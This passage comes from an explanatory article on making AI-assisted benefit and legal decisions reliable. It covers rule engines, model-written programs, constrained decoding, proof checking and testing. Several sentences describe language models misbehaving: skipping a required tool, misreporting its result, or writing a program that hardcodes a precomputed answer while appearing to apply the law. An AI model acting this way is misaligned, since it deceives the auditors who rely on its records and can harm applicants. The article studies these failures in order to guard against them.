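| Use of a scientific method | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| Clinical trial eligibility | 70.8 | 66.0 | 74.4 | 54.5 |
| All tasks | 75.2 | 74.1 | 79.8 | 70.1 |

With the same extraction prompts, letting the rule engine decide scored 9.7 points higher than letting the model decide. Having the model extract the facts and then decide also scored lower than showing it solved examples. The model seems to have added new errors when it saw all the extracted facts together, although Sadowski and Chudziak had expected that it might notice and repair its extraction errors. The models were losing points on logic that looks trivial, since the rules only joined three to five conditions with AND.

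The result for clinical trials needs a different explanation. The main condition in that rule is whether the statement follows from the criteria, and the model judges this during extraction, before the engine runs. The 20-point gap is therefore probably due to the model doing worse when it got a chance to revise its judgement, and is weak evidence about the value of formal logic.

The engine also improved accuracy less than F1. Accuracy was 80.0% with the engine and 77.6% with step-by-step answers. The F1 gain came from recall, which rose from 68.2% to 84.7%, while precision fell from 85.7% to 79.4%. If this carried over to benefits, the office would wrongly refuse fewer people but make payments to more people who don't qualify.

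On hearsay, plain step-by-step answers did slightly better than the rule engine on average, and for six of the eleven models. Qwen 3 scored 85.7 with steps and 68.3 with the engine. The hard part of a hearsay case is working out what a statement is supposed to prove, and a rule engine can't help with that. Weaker models gained less from the design. Across the three tasks, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 6 points lower with the engine than with solved examples, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 11 points higher.

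In their earlier study, Sadowski and Chudziak had the model answer opposite questions, such as whether a statement was made in court and whether it was made out of court. OpenAI's o1 reached an F1 of 92.9 this way, compared with 71.4 with solved examples. But with the newer models, the paired questions lowered the average by 5 points. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that current models need this safeguard less and that each extra question is another chance to make a mistake.

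For a rule as short as Ruth's, a strong model may not need the engine to be accurate. Handschuh and colleagues compared a hybrid of model and engine with a reasoning model that had the rules in its prompt. In simulated interviews of up to 48 questions, the model alone got at least 58 of 60 cases right and the hybrid got all 60. At 64 questions, the model alone got 39 of 60 right, and at 96 it got 31. With reasoning turned off, a model alone got 10 of 30 interviews right and the hybrid got all 30. These interviews were synthetic, most of the measurements used one family of models, and the researchers built the engine they were testing. Still, it is plausible that an engine improves accuracy most when there are many rules to apply or the model is weak. An office with a short rule and a strong model would use an engine mainly to get a record it can check.

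### A new program for every case

In the second design, the model writes code or logical formulas and another program runs them. Program of Thoughts prompting (2022) had models write their calculations as code, so that an interpreter did the arithmetic. Faithful Chain-of-Thought (2023) had the model translate a problem into a chain of symbolic steps for a solver. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), Logic-LM (2023) translates the problem into a symbolic program, runs a deterministic solver, and then has the model refine its translation.

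*SymbolLKG* (2026) compares Logic-LM with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Logic-LM scored 87.6% against 75.3% on logical deduction puzzles, and 43.0% against 35.1% on reasoning questions from law school admission tests. It also led by 8 points on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems. But its average lead across all five benchmarks was only 5 points, which implies that it averaged about 2 points lower than chain-of-thought prompting on the other two.

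A solver carries out whatever the model wrote, including its mistakes. Suppose a model translates the benefit rule into Python like this:

`due = resident and income < 20000 and age >= 65 or disabled`

Python applies "and" before "or", so this line grants the benefit to every disabled person, including Omar, whatever their income and wherever they live. This is nearly the same mistake as in the written trace that grouped the conditions wrongly, and the interpreter makes it every time. The correct version needs brackets around the last two conditions.

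*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 6,232 tasks about American federal tax, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. The model received the relevant rules and the facts of a case, then either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which an interpreter ran. For each new case, the model had to encode the law as well as the facts.

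Using a program to apply the rules can help when, for example, a business-class passenger checks four bags that are all too big or too heavy, and two of them travel free. The total fee depends on which two bags count as free. A program can calculate the total for all six possible pairs and pick the lowest, while a model that reasons in words may stop at the first pair it tries.

Dou and colleagues report results on the hardest tasks in each area. Each cell below gives the scores for a direct answer, a program, and a program when the prompt included example programs, in that order. The first two rows show accuracy. The others show macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", on which random guessing would score around 50.

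| Task | o3 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 34 / 44 / 15 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 41 / 22 / 22 |
| Baggage fees | 38 / 19 / 91 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 6 / 6 / 86 |
| Claims about tax law | 60 / 32 / 30 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 70 / 44 / 29 |
| Immigration appeals | 53 / 49 / 49 | 72 / 66 / 61 | 7 / 63 / 63 |
| Housing law | 21 / 40 / 43 | 18 / 41 / 47 | 32 / 45 / 43 |

Neither programs nor direct answers did better on every task. Programs did much better on baggage fees once the model had examples to follow. Direct answers did better on claims about tax law for seven of the eight general-purpose models tested. On housing law, programs did better for all eight, but even the best score was no better than guessing. Three of the five rows have only 28 to 35 tasks, so gaps of 10 or 15 points there could easily be due to chance.

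The selection of tasks also affects the comparison. To find hard tasks, the researchers had three models write Prolog programs for every task and kept the tasks where at least one attempt failed. This makes programs look worse than they would on a random sample, so the losses on tax claims may be partly due to the selection. The large gains on baggage fees came despite this bias. A milder bias favors programs, because the benchmark only includes tasks for which a model wrote a working program within two tries.

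The examples may have helped with baggage because every case used the same airline's policy, so a model could copy the fee schedule from an example and change only the facts. But every tax case also used the same statute, and the examples lowered o3's accuracy on those cases from 44% to 15%.

### Where the translation goes wrong

When a program fails to run, the office at least knows that something is wrong. Most of the wrong results in DeonticBench gave no such warning, because the program ran normally and returned a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in tasks that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got wrong on every attempt:

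- **The wrong rule.** This accounted for more than 93% of the errors in housing law. The models applied the wrong statute or misread its conditions.
- **The wrong facts.** These caused 42–52% of the errors in calculating tax. A program might encode the right rule but give someone the wrong filing status.
- **The wrong formula.** Numerical errors made up 75–100% of the failures on baggage fees. The interpreter's own arithmetic is reliable, so the fault lies in what the model told it to calculate.
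- **Programming bugs.** These were rare except in immigration appeals, where they caused 23–42% of the errors.

More reasoning before writing the program did not reliably help. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on correct programs, followed by reinforcement learning, raised its baggage score from 16% to 60% when it had examples. Its accuracy on tax owed stayed below 10%.

Strict logical solving is also brittle when the model's formulas are noisy, incomplete or over-constrained, according to *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026). A person who reads "over 65" in one paragraph and "65 or older" in another will usually see that one of them is loosely worded, but a solver that applies both as strict conditions will reject a 65-year-old.

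### Writing the rules once

An office that applies one rule to thousands of people needs to translate it into a program only once. A model can draft the program, people can test and correct it, and every later case can use the same version. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, made by Aethis, for rules with nested exceptions of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B."

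They also had a model apply such rules itself. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented statute about certifying spacecraft. They repeated the seven failures ten times each, and the model got all 70 wrong, so its errors were completely repeatable. A prompt that warned it about the problem cut wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed.

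The company's engine agreed with the benchmark's rules in all 225 cases, but it was executing the same rules that defined the right answers. On a harder set of 20 cases, GPT-5.4 also got every answer right. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks, where the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. The researchers' strongest argument is that a stored program stays the same until someone edits it, whereas a provider can update a model without telling the office. But if a model still reads the applicants' files, an update can change the facts it extracts.

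Models can make mistakes when drafting the rules. In *CPGPrompt* (2026), a model turned clinical guidelines into decision trees, and people checked each tree by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and it was less precise about conditions such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks. *MedGuideX* (2026) automates more of the checking. A second model looks for unclear conditions and branches that lead nowhere, and software then tests whether the finished Python function matches the tree. The software test can't detect whether the tree misrepresents the guideline, so the second model has to catch those errors.

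### A decision tree that the model can call

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. For the benefit, the first question would be whether the applicant is resident, the second whether her income is below 20,000, and the third whether she is 65 or older. A question about disability would follow only if she were younger. For Ruth, the tree returns "due" after three questions, along with the path to that result.

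Kiruluta (2025), in *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents*, makes such trees available to a language model as tools. The system works as follows:

1. One component turns the raw text into a list of features, such as age and income.
2. A coordinating program sends the features to the tree and to the language model.
3. The tree returns a decision and the series of tests that led to it. The model returns its own conclusion and can call other tools, such as a calculator.
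4. The coordinating program combines the results and settles any conflict by priority rules.

Kiruluta reports gains of 7.2% on ProofWriter, a logic benchmark, and 5.3% on the GSM8K word problems. For Ruth, the last step is the important part, because if the language model's conclusion can override the tree's, the decision is no longer deterministic, even though the tree is. Kiruluta also allows trees learned from data as well as trees based on written rules, and a tree learned from an office's past decisions can reproduce that office's mistakes.

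When a model controls the tool, it can also answer without calling the tool, pass it the wrong values or misreport the result. A fixed sequence removes the first risk because the tool always runs. In MedDEx, a system in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a model reads the clinical record, the system always runs the guideline's decision graph as fixed rules, and the model then words the answer.

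To catch misreporting, Handschuh and colleagues check that the model's reply contains the decision word. They warn that this check can fail, because "not admitted" contains "admitted". Ruth could likewise receive a letter saying that her benefit is "not due", and a search for "due" would pass the letter. A fixed letter template would be safer.

Ordinary code can distort a decision too. In one system that Handschuh and colleagues inspected, a function changed the model's answers before passing them to the rules. It turned some "unclear" judgements into "yes" or "no" and recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach the model. The rules then worked correctly on the altered answers, and only a note in a text field showed what had happened.

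### Faithful by construction?

Supporters of these designs can argue that they are faithful by construction, because the program that a reader can inspect is the one that produced the answer. This is true of the last step. An auditor who changes Ruth's income in the record to 21,500 can predict from the rule that the engine will return "not due". No ordinary trace guarantees this. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the decision causally depends on the record and the rule.

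The guarantee doesn't cover how the model produced the record. Sadowski and Chudziak state that the model's interpretation introduces uncertainty that carries through the whole system. The record doesn't show whether the caseworker's note influenced the income figure, and any reason the model gives for a fact has the same problems as a trace. An auditor can check the income against the payslip, but she can't check a vague fact this way. If Ruth spends five months of every year abroad, "resident: yes" is a legal judgement recorded as a plain fact, and the engine applies its rules without re-examining it.

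When the model also writes the program, the auditor has more to check. She can inspect every line, but she has to know both the law and the programming language to notice a missing pair of brackets. A model could also work out the answer first and then write a program that just returns it. Such a program would fully determine the output without applying the law. Dou and colleagues' prompt for housing cases told models not to hardcode the result.

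Some decisions don't follow from any rule that an expert could write down. Sadowski and Chudziak tried their method on diagnosing respiratory infections from patients' symptoms. The model extracted the symptoms correctly and the rule engine applied its criteria exactly as written, but those criteria weren't enough to tell apart infections that can cause the same symptoms. The method's F1 was 0.145, compared with 0.979 when the model was given a few solved examples and no rules.

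Even a suitable rule can contain a mistake. If the regulation requires an income below 20,000 but a programmer writes "20,000 or less", everyone with an income of exactly 20,000 gets money they aren't entitled to, even though their records are accurate and their decisions consistent. But anyone can find the mistake by comparing that one line with the regulation. Once the office has corrected the line, it can rerun the rule on the stored records to find every affected applicant.

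## Can a checker or a fixed format keep the model's own reasoning within bounds?

Deciding whether Ruth is still a resident if she spends five months of every year abroad requires weighing the facts, which a rule engine can't do. An office might want to use a language model for this. Ordinary software can restrict what the model writes, or test its argument afterwards.

### Allowing only valid tokens

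*Constrained decoding* restricts the model one token at a time. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If V is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, an allowed token gets

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), summed over every v in V.

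A *grammar* defines which strings are valid. A *schema* does the same for records, by listing the fields and the values each may take. Many programs exchange such records in a text format called JSON. Suppose a schema requires one field, "verdict", which must be "due" or "not due". If the model would have written "due" 50% of the time, "not due" 30% and "unclear" 20%, the software rules out "unclear" and rescales the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%.

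The office's letter-writing program now always receives a verdict it can process, but the verdict may be wrong. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), masking guarantees that any finished output fits the grammar, but not that the model will finish or that the content is correct. If Ruth's file contains no address, the best answer is "unclear", which the schema doesn't allow.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the same gap on requests to use a software tool. With a schema, the share of Qwen3-8B's requests in a valid format rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid requests every time, and the schema didn't make their requests more accurate.

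### How masking shifts the odds

Masking can also change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose a model starts its output with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Everything it writes after B is valid, but only 10% of what it writes after A is. If we let the model write freely, throw away invalid outputs and try again, the share of accepted outputs that start with A is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 13%.

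Token-by-token masking gives 60% instead. A is a legal first token, so the software doesn't change its probability. It then forces the model to choose one of the few valid continuations.

| Method | Valid output starting with A | Output starting with B | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6% | 40% | 54% |
| Retry until valid | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Token-by-token masking | 60% | 40% | 0% |

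*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model picks five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts 00000 or any string that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The exact correction is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model will end up with a valid output after writing it. For A and B, that means 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 1, which brings back 13% and 87%. Computing this chance exactly is impractical because it depends on everything the model might write next. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program to estimate it from information the masking software already tracks. On average, this cut a standard measure of the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking, and it took at most 1.25 times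 as long.

It is less clear that the distortion makes answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that masking the final answer can't lower the chance of a correct one, as long as the prompt, expected format and reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is valid. Masking divides the correct answer's original probability by a number no greater than 1, so that probability can't fall.

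In the table, if B is the correct answer, masking leaves its chance at 40%, while retrying would have raised it to 87%. Masking also makes the errors harder to see. A program can reject the 54% of outputs that are broken without masking, but the 60% that are wrong with masking all look fine.

In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), enforcing a schema on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. However, many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in records that the software couldn't use. When only usable answers are counted, accuracy hardly changed (12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it).

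### Does a fixed format make the reasoning worse?

Concern that a fixed format can hurt reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which found that models were less accurate when they had to write their reasoning and their answer in two fields of a record. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the drop comes from the instruction to use the format or from masking the tokens that would break it.

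Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking, which blocks tokens that would break the format. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, with thinking turned off. Accuracy averaged 61.5% when the models could write freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when masking enforced the format as well. So most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or no accuracy from the request alone. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, a less common format than JSON, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

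Verma found the opposite on grade-school problems. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by −3.4 to +5.7 points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, if the prompt stays the same, masking can lower a score only if the grammar forbids text the scorer would have accepted. This helps to explain such results. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave credit for a correct answer even when the record around it was broken, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. With that stricter scoring and matched prompts, masking did as well as free decoding or better. The right kind of scoring depends on whether a person or a program will read the answer.

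One of Ray's results doesn't fit either account. He asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to schedule meetings. When it was only instructed to use JSON, every record was valid and 91.5% were correct. Enforcing a schema kept every record valid but lowered the share that were correct to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Since the records were already valid without the schema, masking only invalid tokens would have changed nothing. The two setups must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the decoder enforced a narrower layout than the validity check required.

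The size of the loss also depends on how much the format requires. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. He also asked for the same content in ordinary prose, and used no masking in either case.

| Model | Free step-by-step answer | Same content in prose | JSON template |
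|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost accuracy largely because it ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o-mini still lost accuracy with four times the token limit. Fan concludes that a format does harm when a model is already near the limit of what it can do. That would also explain why Lee and colleagues saw no loss in Haiku, since their templates were much simpler.

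### Reasoning first, format later

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the model can reason freely first, with the schema applied only to the answer. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the example 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model that had to answer inside a JSON record from the first token wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a free draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. Across six models and four datasets, drafting raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% with ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%.

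Other studies also found that this recovers most of the loss. In Fan's experiments, reasoning before formatting restored 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues used a second call only to reformat a finished answer, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in 2. Turning on thinking improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11.

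The order of fields within a single record matters too. If the "verdict" field comes before the "reasons" field, the model has to commit to a verdict before writing any reasoning, and Wei and colleagues' control experiment showed that steps written after the answer don't help. Forcing a model to reply through a software tool can have a similar effect. When Fan did this with GPT-4o-mini, the model skipped the reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

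*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that when software waits for the reasoning to end, the guarantee fails and the answer is empty if the model never closes its reasoning, for instance because it runs out of tokens.

This arrangement protects accuracy by leaving the reasoning unrestricted. The office gets a tidy verdict, and the argument behind it can still contain anything.

### Checking each step of an argument

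Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, check the argument itself. The model gets a numbered list of premises and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis is true, false or uncertain given the premises. Their system has three stages:

1. **Propose.** The model writes a list of claims and a verdict. For each claim, it cites the premises or earlier claims that support it. Software checks that everything cited exists and that no claim depends on a later one. A schema alone can't express these conditions. If a check fails, the model gets one more try. This happened in 34 of 4,085 runs, and only 2 failed again.
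2. **Test.** The system treats each claim as a small logic problem of its own. A language model translates the claim and its cited support into formal logic, and a theorem prover tries to derive the claim from that support. The system keeps the claims that the prover can derive and sets the others aside.
3. **Revise.** If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the hypothesis, and then its opposite, from the premises and the proven claims. If it succeeds, the verdict changes to "true" or "false". The system never changes a verdict that was already "true" or "false".

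For Ruth, one claim might be "Ruth meets the age-or-disability condition", supported by the rule and the line in her file that gives her age. A final claim that the benefit is due would cite that claim and the premises about her residence and income.

The third stage exists because models tend to stop reasoning too early. In one problem, Bob is cold and red. The premises state that cold people are smart, smart people are furry, furry red people are big, big people are kind, and kind, big people are not green. Asked whether Bob is green, Grok 4.3 derived only that he is smart and answered "uncertain", because it found no connection between Bob and being green. The prover completed the deduction and changed the answer to "false".

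The table gives average accuracy over five models. In Logic-LM, LINC and plain whole-problem translation, a model translates the entire problem at once for a solver. If the translation fails, this version of Logic-LM falls back on step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
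| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
| Model's verdict after stage 1 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| Full system | 88.4% | 96.8% | 78.8% |

The full system did best on FOLIO, which has varied natural wording, and on ProverQA, which needs long chains of reasoning. Its leads on both are statistically significant when averaged over the models. On ProofWriter, whose short premises are easy to translate, solver-only methods did just as well.

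Most of the gain, though, comes from running the prover on the premises alone. Without the model's claims, accuracy was already 86.9% on FOLIO and 77.0% on ProverQA. Adding the proven claims raised it by another 1.5 and 1.8 points, respectively, but lowered it by 0.6 points on ProofWriter. Checking did matter once the claims were in use. Adding all of them, proven or not, reduced accuracy on FOLIO to 85.2%.

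Leaving the models' "true" and "false" verdicts alone also worked well on these benchmarks. Letting the prover overrule them would have changed only 13 of 2,500 verdicts, correcting 3 and spoiling 7 that were right. But leaving them alone means a verdict can stand even when some of the steps behind it have failed the test. An office that wanted proven arguments would have to add its own rule, such as sending these cases to a person.

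A failed step isn't proof of a mistake either. The prover rejected 2.8% of steps that applied a single if-then rule, and more than 20% of those that combined several inferences or reworded a premise. Failures are still a useful warning. On FOLIO, the model's first verdict was right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did.

### Which errors each check lets through

An argument can go wrong in its structure, its logic or its premises, and a check on one of these can miss errors in the others.

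| Error | Which check catches it |
|---|---|
| A step cites a premise that isn't on the list | Structure |
| "Ruth is entitled because the benefit is due", and "the benefit is due because Ruth is entitled" | Structure |
| "Ruth is a resident with a low income, so the benefit is due", with no mention of her age | Logical entailment |
| "Every disabled resident gets the benefit, so Omar does" | Truth of premises |
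| The steps are sound but stop early, and the verdict is "uncertain" | None of them |
| The argument is sound, but the caseworker's note decided the verdict | None of them |

The circular argument about Ruth would pass a test of each step by itself, because each half follows from the other. Only the rule that support must come earlier in the list excludes it. Catching the argument that stops early requires something like Canoğlu and Qara's third stage, in which the prover works on the question directly. As for the caseworker's note, Canoğlu and Qara do not claim that proven steps faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

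Translation into formal logic causes errors here too. Of the 378 verdicts that the third stage changed, 52 ended up wrong, and 41 of those came from translations that contradicted themselves. For instance, a translation might treat an exclusive "either ... or" as one that allows both. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the prover can "prove" whichever verdict it tries first.

Neither a schema nor a prover can check whether a premise is true. The benchmarks supplied the premises, so the experiments didn't test this. In an office, someone has to compare each premise with the regulation and the file. For Ruth, that means deciding whether a person who spends five months a year abroad is still a resident, which was the original question. Canoğlu and Qara also tested only strict deduction, not arithmetic or rules with exceptions, which are both common in benefit law.

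### Fixed workflows and runtime rules

Another option is a *fixed workflow*, in which ordinary software takes the model through the same stages in the same order every time. An office could have the model list Ruth's ties to the city, then her ties abroad, and only then judge whether she is a resident.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tests one such required stage on questions about cause and effect. Before answering, the model writes a structured summary of which variables are linked, and in which direction where that is known. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised F1 from 77.5 to 86.5. It also made the answers more repeatable: across three runs with different random seeds, 48 of 1,162 answers changed, compared with 111 without the summary. But a two-stage version in prose scored only 67.6, so splitting a task into stages isn't enough by itself.

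A *runtime rule layer* is software that controls what passes between the model and the user. Much of the writing about such layers describes designs. *Phionyx* (Abak, 2026) proposes one that treats the model's output as a "noisy sensor measurement" and passes it through 46 processing steps in a fixed order. Abak reports that its control signals were identical in 100 repeated runs. He also reports that it uses about 31% less computation than filtering answers after the model has written them, but this figure comes from a simulated cost model that assumes 30% of requests are unsafe.

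Neither result shows that the layer makes better decisions. Its repeatability is also limited, because some of its input comes from the model. If the model describes Ruth as a resident on Monday but not on Tuesday, the layer can reach different decisions on the two days even if its own rules are sound.

A much simpler runtime rule can still be useful. The office could block any letter that grants the benefit to someone whose recorded income is 20,000 or more. That would stop the wrong grant to Omar, however convincing the model's argument for it. It would not stop a wrong refusal to Ruth, which would need a separate rule.

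## What should be tested before anyone relies on step-by-step decisions?

An office can combine a model with rules, schemas and checkers in many ways, but it still has to measure how often the finished system refuses someone like Ruth or pays someone like Omar. Suppose the system reads an applicant's file, writes out steps and returns "due", "not due" or "refer to a caseworker". The office could start with a written standard and then run five tests, in this order:

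| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with known outcomes | An upper limit on the error rate for similar cases | Unusual cases, and the reasons behind the verdicts |
| Repeated runs and rewordings | The same case will usually get the same verdict | Whether that verdict is right |
| Changes to the facts | The verdict responds to the conditions tested and ignores the distractions tested | Conditions and distractions that nobody tested |
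| Premises and inferences | The written arguments are usually sound | Whether those arguments produced the verdicts |
| Edits to decisive steps | The verdict depends on those steps | Whether something else influenced it too |

### The standard and the cost of each error

Testers have to define a right answer in writing before they can count errors. For most applicants, the text of the benefit rule is enough to do this. For someone who spends five months a year abroad, the office also needs guidance on residence, or its testers will mistake disagreements for errors. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (2026) found 52 reasoning defects in models' answers to 100 invented kidney-treatment cases. Of these, 33 were factual errors about drugs. In the other 19, the model applied stricter safety thresholds than the study did, which can be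 defensible caution.

The standard should cover everything in the decision letter. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) counts a predicted payment order as correct only if the exact amount and the date interest starts match the court's. An office that also calculates the payment would need a similar standard.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A wrong refusal might leave Ruth unable to pay her rent, while the office may be able to recover a wrong payment to Omar. A single error rate counts both errors equally. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of a model's 1,664 answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 answers and found 48 clinically significant errors, 15 insignificant ones and 15 correct answers. The office should therefore set separate limits for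 wrong refusals and wrong payments before it sees any results.

### Cases with known outcomes

The best test cases are a random sample of the office's own past files. Past decisions can be wrong, so two experienced caseworkers should decide each case again without seeing the system's answer.

Published benchmark scores may help an office choose between models, but they are a poor substitute for testing on the office's own cases because they don't show the error rate on those cases. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 legal exam questions and 276 tasks based on real Chinese judgments. Scores on the two sets were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), but some differences between models did not carry over. For example, DeepSeek R1 scored 5.7 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the exam questions but 1.5 points lower on the tasks based on real judgments.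 *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks and found that the scores of 34 older models fell, although their ranking stayed fairly stable.

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

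(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. So 300 cases without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, and supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. One failure in 300 raises the 1% bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The bound holds only for cases like those in the sample, and each type of error needs its own bound. If only 100 of the 300 applicants were entitled to the benefit and none were wrongly refused, the upper bound on wrong refusals is about 3% of entitled applicants. If only 10 files involved long stays abroad, the failure rate for such files could still be 26% even if the test found no errors in them.

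The office also needs new cases whenever it changes the system in response to a failure. If it rewrites the prompt until all 300 old cases come out right, it has fitted the prompt to those cases, and the 1% bound no longer applies.

### Repeated runs and rewordings

Next, the office runs each case several times and in several wordings. These runs measure repeatability, but they don't count as extra cases for the bound. Running Ruth's file 300 times without an error shows that the system is reliable on that file, but not whether it is reliable on Omar's.

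Suppose the system always fails on 5% of files, such as those with two sources of income, and never on the rest. If the office tests 30 files ten times each, it has a 21% chance of seeing no failure (0.95³⁰). If it uses the same 300 runs to test 300 different files, that chance falls to about one in five million (0.95³⁰⁰).

Cases can also overlap in less obvious ways. Han and colleagues' 276 tasks come from only 56 judgments, because each judgment raised several legal issues and they asked for arguments on both sides of each. If a model misunderstands a judgment, it may fail on every task based on it. If a model had no failures on such a set, a cautious tester would count 56 cases rather than 276, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 5%. Han and colleagues resampled whole judgments in some of their calculations to allow for this overlap.

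Rewording a question can reveal errors that a single pass misses. In the Finnish study, 35 of the 1,664 questions (2.1%) got a right answer with one wording and a wrong answer with another, and 16 of those wrong answers were clinically significant. That may be tolerable for a search tool that a doctor checks, but at that rate, an office that decides 10,000 claims a year would have about 210 verdicts that depend on how someone worded the file.

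### Changes to the facts

A system that always answers "due" passes every repeatability test, so the office has to change the facts as well. Starting from Ruth's file, it could make these edits:

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Age from 67 to 64 | Changes to "not due" |
| Age from 67 to 64, and a disability added | Stays "due" |
| Income from 18,500 to 19,999 | Stays "due" |
| Income from 18,500 to 20,000 | Changes to "not due" |
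| Different name and birthplace | Stays "due" |
| Caseworker's note deleted | Stays "due" |
| All evidence of residence deleted | Changes to "refer" |

The edits at 19,999 and 20,000 check the exact boundary, which a random sample of files might never include. The edit that combines age and disability checks whether the system groups the conditions correctly. The office should make such edits to many files, since seven edits to Ruth's file cover only one case.

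Someone who knows the rule should confirm that each edit affects the correct answer as expected. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 edits to medical questions that were not supposed to change the right answer. They found no edit that both thought had clearly changed it. They also reviewed 75 cases in which a model's answer had changed, and both judged the change harmful in 13% of them. In one, the model switched a patient with signs of sepsis from urgent to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic details.

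### Premises and inferences

Next, a reviewer checks whether each step's premises match the file and the regulation, and then whether its conclusion follows. In the protocol in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), clinicians label each segment of a trace as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They mark a plausible statement as incorrect if it leaves out an important qualification. By that standard, "Residents over 65 get the benefit" would be marked incorrect because it omits the income limit.

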